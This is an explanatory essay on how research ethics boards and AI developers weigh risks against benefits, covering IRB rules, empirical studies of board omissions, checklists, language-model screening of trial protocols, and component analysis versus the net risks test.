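# Structured checklists versus intuitive judgement in risk-benefit review of research and AI deployment

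## What a risk-benefit review decides, and how reviewers say they decide it

A risk-benefit review decides, before an activity goes ahead, whether its possible benefits justify its possible harms. Standing committees at hospitals and universities have reviewed research on people this way for decades. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now make a similar decision before releasing one. Reviewers in both settings can follow a fixed procedure, with set questions and perhaps numbers, or they can read the material and rely on their overall impression. People who study these reviews disagree about which approach works better. Some want explicit formulas. The bioethicist David Resnik holds that intuition will always play some part, whatever the procedure. Sceptics think written procedures mostly hide a judgement that somebody has already made.

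### What an ethics board has to find

In the United States the committee is an institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on people before it starts. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. An IRB must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one from outside the institution. A member with a conflict of interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not help review it.

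The board's duties come from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an IRB may approve a study only if it finds the risks "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The board must also find, for instance, that the researchers have minimized the risks, will choose subjects fairly and will ask for consent. It cannot approve a study that fails one of these requirements, even if the balance of risk and benefit is good.

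The rule also limits the board to considering the risks and benefits that the research itself adds. If a cancer patient who already receives chemotherapy joins a study that calls for two extra biopsies, the board weighs the biopsies but not the chemotherapy. The board should also ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

Senior officials at an institution may block a study that its IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB has turned down.

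### Where the standard came from, and what it leaves open

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974 to work out the principles behind such reviews. This followed reports of abuses that included the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979) asked boards to aim for a "systematic, nonarbitrary analysis of risks and benefits" as far as they could.

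The commissioners said that a board preparing such an analysis should first check whether the assumptions behind the research hold up. It should then separate the nature of each harm from its probability and size, explain how the estimates were made, and compare the investigator's figures with known facts or other studies. They expected this to make reviews more rigorous and reduce misunderstandings between boards and investigators.

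They also noted that people who speak of a "small risk" often leave it unclear whether they mean a small chance or a small injury. Strictly, a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a headache is a much smaller risk than the same chance of a stroke. The word "benefit" doesn't include a probability. To compare the two, a reviewer needs the expected benefit, which is a possible benefit discounted by the chance that it will not occur.

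The *Belmont Report* says much less about the weighing itself. The commissioners remarked that "balanced" and "in a favorable ratio" are metaphors, and they thought that quantitative techniques would rarely be available. They wrote that risks and benefits to the subject should "normally carry special weight" but did not suggest how much, and added that other interests may sometimes justify the risks by themselves.

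The philosopher Alex Rajczi starts from this gap in *Making Risk-Benefit Assessments of Medical Research Protocols* (2004). He observes that the standard codes all demand an acceptable combination of risks and benefits but almost never explain how to tell whether a study has one. The federal regulations go furthest, but even they only help a board decide what to count. A national bioethics commission had similarly found in 2001 that there are "no clear criteria" by which IRBs can judge whether risks are reasonable (quoted in Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012, *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*).

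Rajczi gives an example that he considers one of the easiest a review board might meet. An experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a treatment that would slightly reduce the nausea of 5,000 lung cancer patients. It also exposes each of 100 subjects to a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying four months early. On average, half a patient gains some relief, and the subjects together lose a little under one day of life. Rajczi admits he has no idea whether that is a good trade, and doubts that anyone else has a firm enough grasp of the relative value of the two outcomes to know. The example also supplies every probability, whereas a real board would have to estimate them.

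### Four ways of reaching a verdict

Suppose researchers want to draw spinal fluid from healthy volunteers with a needle in the lower back. A review board could reach its decision in several ways, and the differences matter a good deal in this debate.

One member reads the proposal and immediately feels that two punctures in a week are too many, but cannot explain why one would have been fine. This is intuition, a judgement reached without conscious steps of reasoning that the member could set out. It may be a very good judgement, and an experienced neurologist's unease probably deserves more attention than a newcomer's.

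Another board uses a checklist, a fixed list of items that a reviewer must address before deciding. For example, the reviewer might have to state who will treat a volunteer who develops a severe headache. The form doesn't specify how much weight to give the answer.

A mechanical rule goes further, using a formula to combine ratings into a verdict in the same way every time. Bernabe and colleagues present an illustrative table in which a committee scores a new psychiatric drug and the standard one on several points, including suicidal ideation and dosage, multiplies each score by a weight for its importance, and adds up the results. They offer the totals to help show where members disagree. The table would become a mechanical rule only if the committee agreed beforehand to accept the result, and people would still have chosen every score and weight.

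Under structured judgement, people also make the final decision, but first they rate set questions separately and in a set order. For the spinal-fluid study, each member might write down a rating for the chance of a headache, then one for how bad it would be, then one for the value of the knowledge, before voting on the study as a whole. A checklist can be part of this, but a checklist alone doesn't require members to rate each question separately or to delay their verdict.

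### What board members told interviewers

In *The Assessment of the Risk/Benefit Ratio of Phase II Cancer Clinical Trials*, Van Luijn, Keus and colleagues (2002) interviewed 53 IRB members from six research hospitals and specialised cancer centres in the Netherlands about how they assess risks and benefits. Phase II trials are fairly early studies that test, usually in small groups of patients, whether a treatment shows signs of working.

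Few of the members said that they weighed risks and benefits systematically. More often they went by an overall impression, or preferred to leave the weighing to the board as a whole or to their patients. (If enough members leave it to the board as a whole, it is hard to see who on the board does it.)

The members also considered different benefits and risks. While 68% named psychosocial benefits of taking part, only 25% named the effectiveness of the treatment as a possible benefit. Toxicity and side effects were the most commonly named risks, and about two-thirds of members also mentioned psychosocial harms or a loss of quality of life. Two colleagues who start from different lists and combine them by different private methods may well disagree about the same trial without a reason that either would defend. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is called noise. The interviews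 make it plausible that Dutch boards had a noise problem, but they did not measure it.

Depending on the item, between a quarter and two-thirds of members told van Luijn and colleagues that trial protocols gave too little information about the likelihood, size and duration of risks and benefits. Between 15% and 34% felt less than fully competent to judge various aspects of a protocol, such as the feasibility of the study or the adequacy of its methods, and members who were not physicians felt this most. *Evaluating the Risks and Benefits of Phase II and III Clinical Cancer Trials*, a later paper that also drew on interviews with 53 Dutch members, lists the lack of evaluation criteria among the difficulties they often mentioned. Rajczi found the same gap in the codes.

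These percentages should be read with some caution. In a group this size, 15% is about eight people, and the data come from one country and one kind of trial, more than twenty years ago. The members were also describing their own thinking, which people do imperfectly. Some who claimed to be systematic may have decided early, while an "overall impression" may have come from carefully comparing harms and benefits without tracking the steps.

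The members who would leave the weighing to their patients come close to a position that Rajczi defends on philosophical grounds. He argues that a board should ask whether competent and informed people, reasoning clearly from their own values, would agree to enter a study, rather than whether the study will do more good than harm. He starts from how liberal societies treat risky offers in general. Shops may sell straight razors because a sensible adult might want one, but a zoo may not sell visitors the chance to hand-feed the lions, mainly because only someone who had misjudged the danger would accept.

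Rajczi's test requires less calculation from the board, but it has consequences that many ethicists would resist. Payment counts as a benefit, so a high enough fee can make a risky study acceptable, provided the money does not impair people's reasoning. A study that does more harm than good can also pass if informed volunteers want to make the sacrifice. Rajczi accepts both results, but he does not let board members leave the weighing to the patients and rely on each patient's consent. He wants the board to settle first whether any competent, informed person would agree to take part, and he treats consent as a separate requirement.

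### Who decides at an AI company

An AI developer's decision to release a model has the same general structure as a research review, although it involves no volunteers or protocol. The developer publishes a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its review process in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. Staff experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report must explain whether, and why, the company believes that the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any plans that depend on it. They inform the board of directors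 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves, however, when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models create anyway. Competitors have mattered more in the policy since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to reduce its own risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did.

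At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major release. This makes it look more like an IRB, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes every final decision, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

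OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers readers to the 2025 document for details of who decides. This arrangement may not last, since OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the older framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*). In November, OpenAI described the group's role more loosely in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), writing that the company's decisions on whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. The same post announced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

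OpenAI's framework sets thresholds in advance and states the response required when a model crosses one. If a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, for example, the company must have strong safeguards in place before release. This process is only partly mechanical, because the finding that a model has crossed a threshold also reflects what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such a judgement need not be intuitive, since the people who make it may be able to give detailed reasons. Still, neither company has published a formula for the last step, and an IRB member would find about as little guidance on how to weigh risks against benefits in these policies as in the Common Rule.

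### How the two kinds of review differ

AI developers review their own products. IRBs are not fully independent either, since many belong to the university or hospital that wants the research done, and most of their members work there. But a hospital director cannot overrule an IRB's refusal, while OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, subject to the board.

AI companies have begun to give outsiders a role in review. Anthropic must obtain at least one external review when a report covers models above a certain level of capability and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained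 that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Neither company's arrangement gives the outside reviewers a veto.

Consent is the other large difference. A volunteer for the spinal-fluid study hears about the headaches and can decline. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and nearly all of the victims would be people who hadn't agreed to the risk. Rajczi's test, which avoids the weighing problem, is reasonable for medical research because investigators can inform each subject and check that the subject understands. Nobody can do that for everyone a model might harm, so a developer has to compare dangers to some people with benefits to others.

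An AI developer also has to weigh a wider range of risks and benefits than an IRB does. An IRB should not consider the long-range effects of new knowledge, but a developer has to consider what thousands or millions of people might eventually do with a model. The developer usually has less of a track record on which to base its estimates.

### The steps of a review

Bernabe and colleagues argue that ethics boards have difficulty partly because the usual procedures combine several tasks. They distinguish four steps: analysis (gathering and setting out the possible harms and benefits), evaluation against some criterion, changes to the plan that would reduce the risk, and the decision itself.

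A somewhat finer division into steps suits both boards and AI developers. Reviewers list the issues a proposal raises and divide the proposal into parts they can examine separately. They estimate how likely and how serious the harms are, and combine those estimates with the expected benefits. If several people share the decision, they have to combine their views into one verdict. Reviewers compare the result with a limit, if they have set one, and record their decision and reasons.

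## Checklists as a guard against omissions

Listing the issues is probably the easiest step of a review to turn into a procedure. A checklist gives reviewers questions they might not have thought of, but they still have to decide how much each answer matters.

### What reviewers find on the forms

One example is UT Southwestern's *Initial Review of Research IRB Reviewer Checklist*, which board members at the Texas medical centre complete before a meeting. They use it to organize their presentation to the board, and staff later use it to write the minutes and the letter to the investigator. Most questions have boxes for yes, no and not applicable. According to the instructions, "yes" means an item is acceptable, and "no" flags something the board may need to discuss.

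In the section of the form headed "Are the Risks Reasonable in Relationship to the Benefits?", the reviewer checks that the protocol lists all the foreseeable risks and that the investigators have minimized them. For procedures that offer the volunteer no direct benefit, the reviewer then ticks a box to confirm that the risks are reasonable in relation to the importance of the expected knowledge. This item repeats the Common Rule's standard without explaining how to apply it, for example how to weigh the risks of a lumbar puncture against the value of a finding about dementia.

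Some of the form's questions also contradict its instructions. One is whether an alternative design would reduce the harm while still serving the study's purpose, and another is whether fewer participants would be enough. A "yes" to either is a serious objection, but a hurried reviewer who ticks down the "yes" column would record it as an approval.

Although the form assigns no weights, its layout may affect what reviewers focus on. It has twelve boxes for the basic elements of a consent form, such as the expected duration of participation, and one for whether the knowledge to be gained justifies the risks of procedures without direct benefit.

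*IRB Protocol Review Standards*, a form that the US National Institutes of Health revised in 2007, has board members tick a level of risk and a type of benefit. The risk levels run from no more than minimal (roughly, the risks of daily life or a routine check-up) to more than a minor increase over minimal. The benefit types include knowledge about the subject's disorder with no direct benefit to the subject. No rule connects the two answers, so a board could tick the highest risk and no direct benefit and still approve the study if it thought the combination reasonable.

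Whoever writes such a list settles some ethical questions in advance. The NIH form states that payment is not a benefit, whereas Rajczi would count it as one. A member who follows the form will leave payment out of the balance, perhaps without noticing that anyone disagrees.

Some newer guidance includes a caution that its questions don't have fixed weights. The MRCT Center's *Research Ethics Review* (2025), a set of questions for committees that review clinical trials, warns that the relevance and importance of the questions vary from trial to trial.

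A long list also wastes time when most of the items don't apply. To avoid this, Boston Medical Center and Boston University built an electronic checklist that branches, according to Relias Media's *Smart Checklists Keep IRB on Track With Study Reviews*. Users see the regulatory categories for research on minors only if the study will enrol children, and they then have to place the study in one of them. The administrator spent several weeks programming the checklist and thought it contained more than 1,000 rules. The rules determine which questions appear, and the board still decides the outcome of the review.

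In Boston, office staff complete the checklist before the board sees the study, so that members don't spend the meeting on minor errors. In one case, an investigator had not asked permission to skip signed consent, but the consent form had no signature lines. Each document might look fine on its own, but staff noticed the conflict because the checklist had them compare the two. One staff member told Relias Media that they now catch everything on the first review. This enthusiastic claim comes from someone who helped present the system at a conference, and the article gives no error rates from before or after the checklist was introduced.

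### What boards leave out

The Dutch board members who talked to van Luijn and colleagues described their own habits. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) taped 20 board meetings at 10 leading American academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. They also read the 104 applications under review. For each application, they noted which relevant Common Rule requirements the paperwork did not adequately cover, then checked whether anyone at the meeting raised them.

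| Requirement | Applications that left it open | Reviews in which nobody raised it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 | 60% |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 | 57% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| Minimizing risk | 82 | 17 | 21% |
| Protecting vulnerable groups | 55 | 7 | 13% |

Consent got far more attention. Boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews and asked questions about it or requested changes in 92 (88% of all reviews).

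Other writers often give the share of reviews that left out the comparison of risks and benefits as 50% rather than 57%, and both figures are right. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* explains that only 13 of the 104 applications compared risks and benefits well enough by themselves. Boards took up the comparison in 39 of the other 91 cases. The remaining 52 reviews are 57% of the 91 and half of the full 104. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) gives the 50% figure. It also describes the 21% as a share of studies above minimal risk, whereas Lidz and colleagues' own summary defines those 82 cases by what the application had failed to cover.

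This is fairly strong evidence that boards leave things out. The centres were well funded, and members who knew about the recorder had good reason to be thorough. But some members who said nothing may have compared the risks and benefits privately and seen no problem. If so, their colleagues had no chance to disagree with them, and that chance is much of the reason for having a committee. The recordings also can't show how many of the 52 decisions would have changed if somebody had raised the question in the meeting.

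Lidz told Relias Media that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but didn't always cover everything. Boards often assumed that the research was worthwhile, and Lidz admitted that it is hard for a board to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. The consent form is much easier to work on because members have a text in front of them and can edit it. A board member who heard about the findings agreed, saying "we spend all of our time fussing about the wording of the consent form" (quoted in *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013)).

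Lidz proposes a modest remedy in which the chair would keep a list of the Common Rule's requirements and make sure the board had addressed each one before moving on. Staff could use a carefully designed checklist to handle some topics, such as privacy, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk. Even so, some boards in Lidz's study already had checklists about vulnerable groups, yet nobody at the meeting asked why the research under review had excluded those groups.

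A later survey suggests that most boards now have some kind of form and want more help than it gives. Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, surveyed 148 chairs, co-chairs and vice-chairs of IRBs at American medical schools and research hospitals, mostly about the first trials of a drug in people. While 91% of them thought their board did an excellent or very good job of analysing risks and benefits, 38% did not call their board "very prepared" to analyse the risks, 42% to analyse the knowledge a trial might produce, and a third to make the final judgement on whether the risks are reasonable.

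The two sets of answers seem inconsistent, and Baugh and colleagues suspect that some chairs gave the answer that sounded best. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the worried third includes every chair who ticked "mostly prepared", and no chair called a board unprepared. Chairs of boards that reviewed more early trials also rated their boards as better prepared.

For early trials in neurology, 78% of the IRB chairs said their board used a standard review template and no other standardized process. When asked what would help, 77% wanted a standardized process for analysing risks and benefits, 77% wanted specific guidance from the federal office that oversees IRBs, and 77% wanted software to summarize the published evidence on a drug. Two-thirds liked the idea of an outside group that would do the analysis and advise the board.

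These boards also lack some information that a better checklist can't supply. Only about half of the chairs thought that the animal and laboratory studies gave them enough information about the risks or possible benefits of an early trial. A checklist can remind a member to look for the animal data, but if the data are poor, the member still has to guess.

A tick can also reassure people more than it should. Before researchers in the United States test an unapproved drug on people, they generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the UT Southwestern form has a box for whether they have it. Nine in ten of the chairs said this clearance gave them some assurance that a trial's risks and benefits were in balance. Baugh and colleagues call that reliance inappropriate, because the FDA assesses the risks at this stage but has no mandate to weigh them against the benefits,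 which is the board's job.

### Whether checklists improve results

It is hard to tell whether a board reached the right decision, so researchers have learned more about checklists in fields where they can count failures. The best-studied case is surgery. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization list at eight hospitals in eight countries, some rich and some poor. Surgical teams stopped at three points during an operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and whether the patient had received antibiotics. After the hospitals introduced the list, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

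Those results were remarkable for such a simple tool, and health authorities quickly adopted the idea. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

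Several explanations are plausible. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used the list. The province required hospitals to report their compliance, and they reported almost perfect compliance, but staff could tick the boxes without stopping to talk. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the list to their teams. But that study had no control group, so those hospitals might have been improving anyway, or their staff might have taken more care because researchers were watching. Ontario's death rate was also less than half as high to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

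These explanations are compatible, and the two studies can't separate them. Still, the Ontario results are discouraging for anyone who expects a form to improve ethics review simply because members must complete it. Surgery was also the easier case, because most items on a surgical list are things a team either has or hasn't done, such as counting the sponges. An ethics reviewer, though, can sincerely tick "Are the risks reasonable?" without having thought very hard about it.

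No trial seems to have randomly assigned ethics boards to work with or without a checklist and compared the quality of their decisions. One small experiment came fairly close, in a scientific review committee, which examines the methods of proposed studies. For each of 28 protocols involving human subjects, one member used a checklist of what a good report of that kind of study should contain, while another followed only the usual procedure. Members with the checklist rejected about a third fewer protocols, although the difference could have been due to chance. The two reviewers of the same protocol agreed hardly more often than they would have by guessing. It also isn't clear that fewer rejections are an improvement, since nobody had established which protocols should have been rejected.

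CONSORT, a list agreed on by journal editors and researchers, sets out what the report of a randomized trial should include, but many reports still omit some of it. In one of the two trials in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, the peer reviewers of half the manuscripts received an email reminding them of ten of the items. Articles in this group reported 69.3% of the ten items adequately, against 66.6% in the control group. The difference of 2.7 percentage points was well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). Telling reviewers what to look for was evidently not enough, but they were free to ignore the email, so a form that a board member must complete and hand in might do better.

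Projects that add questions to ethics review tend to measure little, as a recent example shows. Makridis and colleagues piloted a supplementary set of questions for IRBs reviewing research that involves AI. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a critique from March 2026, objects that the pilot recorded reviewers' attitudes, such as how easy they found a study to assess, but did not show whether the questions changed any decision or protected anyone. One item asks investigators to describe the transparency of their AI system but gives reviewers no criteria for judging the description, so an investigator could complete it with two vague sentences.

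### Language models as screeners

People often miss errors and omissions in long documents. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in manuscripts about randomized trials. Peer reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter of them found one or none. Specialists can do the checking instead. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked 12 of the 24 manuscripts in the trial. But few journals have the resources to do this routinely, and a busy ethics board would struggle too.

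Language models aren't subject to fatigue on long checklists, which makes screening an obvious use for them. In the most detailed test so far, *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) turned CONSORT and SPIRIT, the equivalent list for trial protocols, into 119 narrow multiple-choice questions. Narrow questions matter because a single item on the original lists often has several parts. For instance, one SPIRIT item covers care after the trial and compensation for harm, and a protocol that mentions only the care might be marked as satisfying the whole item.

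Human annotators answered the questions for 100 protocols and the 100 articles that reported the results of the same trials. The researchers then automated the task. A small specialized model picked out the passages relevant to each item, and OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the questions from those passages. The system's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1, was 0.822. The score rose to 0.893 when people chose the passages.

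In a small side test with ten questions and ten documents, the researchers gave GPT-5 the full text and had it find the evidence itself, and its score dropped to 0.476. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, and newer models may well handle full documents better, but the result suggests that finding the right passage was harder for the model than judging it. This is a problem for a screener, because the most useful thing it can report is that no such passage exists. The human annotators were also imperfect, and agreed least on questions that required interpretation, such as whether a study's researchers had planned an adjusted analysis in advance.

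Jiang and colleagues tested whether documents are complete, which is only part of what an ethics board needs to know. For example, 97% of the 200 documents stated where the researchers had obtained ethics approval or planned to seek it, which satisfies the checklist item but doesn't show whether the approval was wise.

Studies of ethics paperwork have been much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the volunteer information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Each system checked the sheets against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority, using 32 set queries, and two reviewers marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Claude was the most accurate and found more departures from the guidance. Six applications are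 enough to show that the approach can work, but too few to estimate how often it will miss something.

In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) had GPT-4o review the statistical plans of trials for 15 drugs and other interventions, then used ChatGPT and Grok to grade the reviews. This is convenient, but a model may miss the same problems as the model it is grading.

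The available products look weaker than the research systems. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, published in January 2026, cites a preliminary survey of 42 chatbot applications for IRB work. Developers had trained only four specifically for this work, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what an IRB does, what kinds of research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

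*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could extract the aims and background, the design, and the risks and benefits from Japanese research documents, with ten runs of each task. GPT-4o was fully accurate in all ten runs on the design and on the risks and benefits, and in eight on the aims and background. A single assessor marked the results, with no human board for comparison. Extraction is also easier than screening, because the model only has to repeat what the investigators wrote.

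With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o listed between three and eight benefits to participants, and the list changed from run to run. With a prompt that specified where to look and how to lay out the answer, it gave the same two every time: closer follow-up care and more treatment options. The structured prompt removed "compensation for health risks" and "protection of personal information", which appeared in some of the other lists but which most ethicists would say are not benefits of taking part. It also removed "improvement in quality of life", which a board might have wanted to ask about.

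## Dividing a study into parts before judging it

A board with a complete list of risks and benefits can still misjudge a study by adding everything together. Most trials contain several procedures, and the benefit of one can seem to justify the risk of another that helps only the researchers.

### A drug trial with an added biopsy

Suppose a trial gives 100 adults with a liver disease a new drug and another 100 the standard one. About 50 in 100 patients go into remission on the standard drug, and the researchers hope the new one will raise that to 60. Six months in, they also want to do a needle biopsy of the liver on everyone taking the new drug, to learn how it works. The results won't affect anyone's treatment, and each biopsy carries a 1 in 100 chance of a bleed that puts the patient in hospital.

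A board that looks at the trial as a whole would weigh ten extra remissions against one bleed and probably approve, even though the patients could have the remissions without the biopsies. By the same reasoning, the board could approve a biopsy five times as dangerous, since ten remissions still look better than five bleeds. Ethicists call this reasoning the "package deal". The national bioethics commission that found no clear criteria for IRBs in 2001 advised against it. According to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*, the commission recommended that boards evaluate each component separately and not let the benefits of one justify the risks of another.

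Judging a study as a whole can also make a fairly safe one seem dangerous. In *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* (2004), the bioethicist Charles Weijer discusses patients who face life-threatening complications whether or not they join a trial. A review board may conclude that the research poses a "serious risk" when it adds only a few blood tests and some data copied from monitors and charts. Weijer thinks this kind of confusion has delayed important trials. His argument assumes that the trial's treatments are about as good as ordinary care. If one of them is worse, the study adds that risk too.

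Before judging the parts of a study, a board has to decide which of them belong to the research. In *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, the bioethicist David Wendler (2006) describes a hypothetical malaria trial in which all the children get standard treatment and half also get an experimental drug. Staff take some blood for the children's care and some for research, and occasionally draw a little extra for research when a child needs a blood test anyway. Wendler counts the experimental drug, the research draws and the extra blood as research. In a country where these children would otherwise go untreated, the standard treatment would count too. So a board first has to judge what would happen to the participants without the study, which may be hard to know where medical care is patchy.

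### Component analysis

Weijer developed component analysis with Paul Miller. A board that uses it sorts a study's procedures into two groups and applies a different test to each. Therapeutic procedures have "therapeutic warrant", meaning that evidence suggests they may benefit the participant. Non-therapeutic procedures serve only to answer the study's question. In the liver trial, both drugs are therapeutic and the research biopsy is not.

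A therapeutic procedure must meet the standard of clinical equipoise, which requires honest, professional disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. The researchers' hope of 60 remissions doesn't establish whether experts disagree. Some liver specialists may find the early results convincing, while others expect the new drug to do slightly worse than the standard one. If every specialist already expected 60 remissions, the trial would not meet the requirement, because half the patients would be getting a treatment that doctors knew to be inferior.

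According to Weijer, the board's members read the protocol's justification and the relevant literature, and consult impartial experts if necessary. They then decide, without polling specialists, whether experts would disagree if the evidence were widely known. This takes considerable judgement, since the disagreement is partly hypothetical and nobody has said how many dissenters are enough.

The board first makes sure that the researchers have reduced the biopsy's risk as far as sound science allows. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients will need a liver biopsy around that time for their own care, and the researchers can use some of the same tissue. That leaves 60 research biopsies, which would cause 0.6 bleeds on average. The board must still judge whether those 60 are necessary.

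Members then decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable in relation to the knowledge the study may produce. Weijer says this decision requires both the scientific and the community members of the board, but gives no scale for comparing 0.6 bleeds with a better understanding of a drug.

A further limit may apply to people who cannot consent, such as children. Their non-therapeutic risk must be no more than a minor increase over the risks of daily life, and the board judges this by analogy. A 1 in 100 chance of a bleed that needs hospital care would be hard to fit under that limit, so a children's version of the trial would probably have to drop the research biopsies.

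### The net risks test

Wendler and Franklin Miller, who both worked at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a rival method, the net risks test. (The two Millers are on opposite sides of this argument.) *Assessing research risks systematically* (2007) sets out the test. The board minimizes all the risks, then compares each procedure with the alternatives open to the patient, including not having the procedure at all. It doesn't sort procedures into therapeutic and non-therapeutic.

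A procedure that is at least as good for the patient as every alternative has no net risk. If the board thinks the new liver drug is as good for the patient as the standard one, the drug passes. The alternative to a research biopsy is no biopsy, which is better for the patient, so the whole 1 in 100 chance of a bleed is net risk.

Someone first has to judge whether a drug's possible benefits outweigh its side effects. Wendler's teaching slides, *The Ethics in Risk-Benefit Judgments*, suggest an "informed clinician test" for this. The benefits justify the risks if a well-informed doctor would recommend the procedure to the patient or would be indifferent. This gives board members a more definite question, although they have to imagine the doctor's answer, and real doctors may differ.

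The board next asks whether the net risk of each procedure is excessive and whether the knowledge to be gained justifies it. Finally, it adds up the net risks across the study, because many small risks can amount to a large one. If the researchers took three biopsies from each patient instead of one, the chance of at least one bleed would rise to about 3 in 100. That sum is easy because the harms are all of one kind. When a study combines bleeding, radiation and nausea, the board has to compare unlike harms, and Wendler and Miller don't provide a common unit.

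Component analysis has no separate step for assessing a study's total risk. But a board that uses it weighs the non-therapeutic risks against the study's value, so a careful board should still notice the three biopsies.

### Where the verdicts differ

For the original liver trial, both methods stop the benefits of one part of the study from offsetting the risks of another, and both leave the board with the same question about 0.6 bleeds. Small changes to the trial can make the two methods give different results.

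| Version of the trial | Component analysis | Net risks test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are divided between the two drugs, and 60 patients have a research biopsy | Passes if the knowledge is worth 0.6 bleeds | Passes if the knowledge is worth 0.6 bleeds |
| The study drug is an older one that works equally well but causes nausea in 6 patients per 100 instead of 4 | Fails, because no expert would prefer the older drug | May pass, if the knowledge is also worth two extra cases of nausea |
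| The biopsy also reveals an unrelated, treatable condition in 1 patient in 200 | Depends on how the board defines "therapeutic" | The board sets this benefit against the risk of a bleed and judges what remains |

Wendler and Miller point out that researchers do sometimes give older drugs, which act on the body differently, to learn what causes a disease. Under component analysis, a board could accept biopsies that put people in hospital and still have to reject the trial over a little extra nausea, however much researchers might learn from it.

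Wendler and Miller find this arbitrary and offer a closer comparison, between two studies with equal risks and value. In one, people with depression stay off medication while researchers scan their brains. In the other, which tests a new treatment, some participants go untreated for the same length of time. Component analysis would allow the scanning study, if the risks were low enough, but not the treatment trial, because leaving patients untreated fails clinical equipoise. If the aim is only to protect people from excessive risk, it is hard to see why the verdicts should differ.

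Defenders of component analysis also want to ensure that patients in a trial receive competent care. Paul Miller and Weijer argue in *Equipoise and the Duty of Care in Clinical Research* (2007) that patients are entitled to such care as well as to protection from undue harm, and that clinical equipoise secures it. On this view, a doctor who knowingly gives a patient the worse drug fails in a duty to that patient, even if the difference is slight, whereas adding a biopsy is asking the patient for a favour. The disagreement is therefore about whether a physician running a trial still owes participants what a physician owes a patient. If so, there is a reason to judge nausea from the drug and bleeding from the biopsy by different standards.

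Paul Miller and Weijer also accuse Franklin Miller of inconsistency, because he rejected clinical equipoise but endorsed component analysis in a 2003 paper with Wendler and another colleague. The charge may rest partly on terminology. Wendler and Franklin Miller use "component analysis" to mean only assessing procedures one at a time, which they support. They call the two-group version "dual-track assessment".

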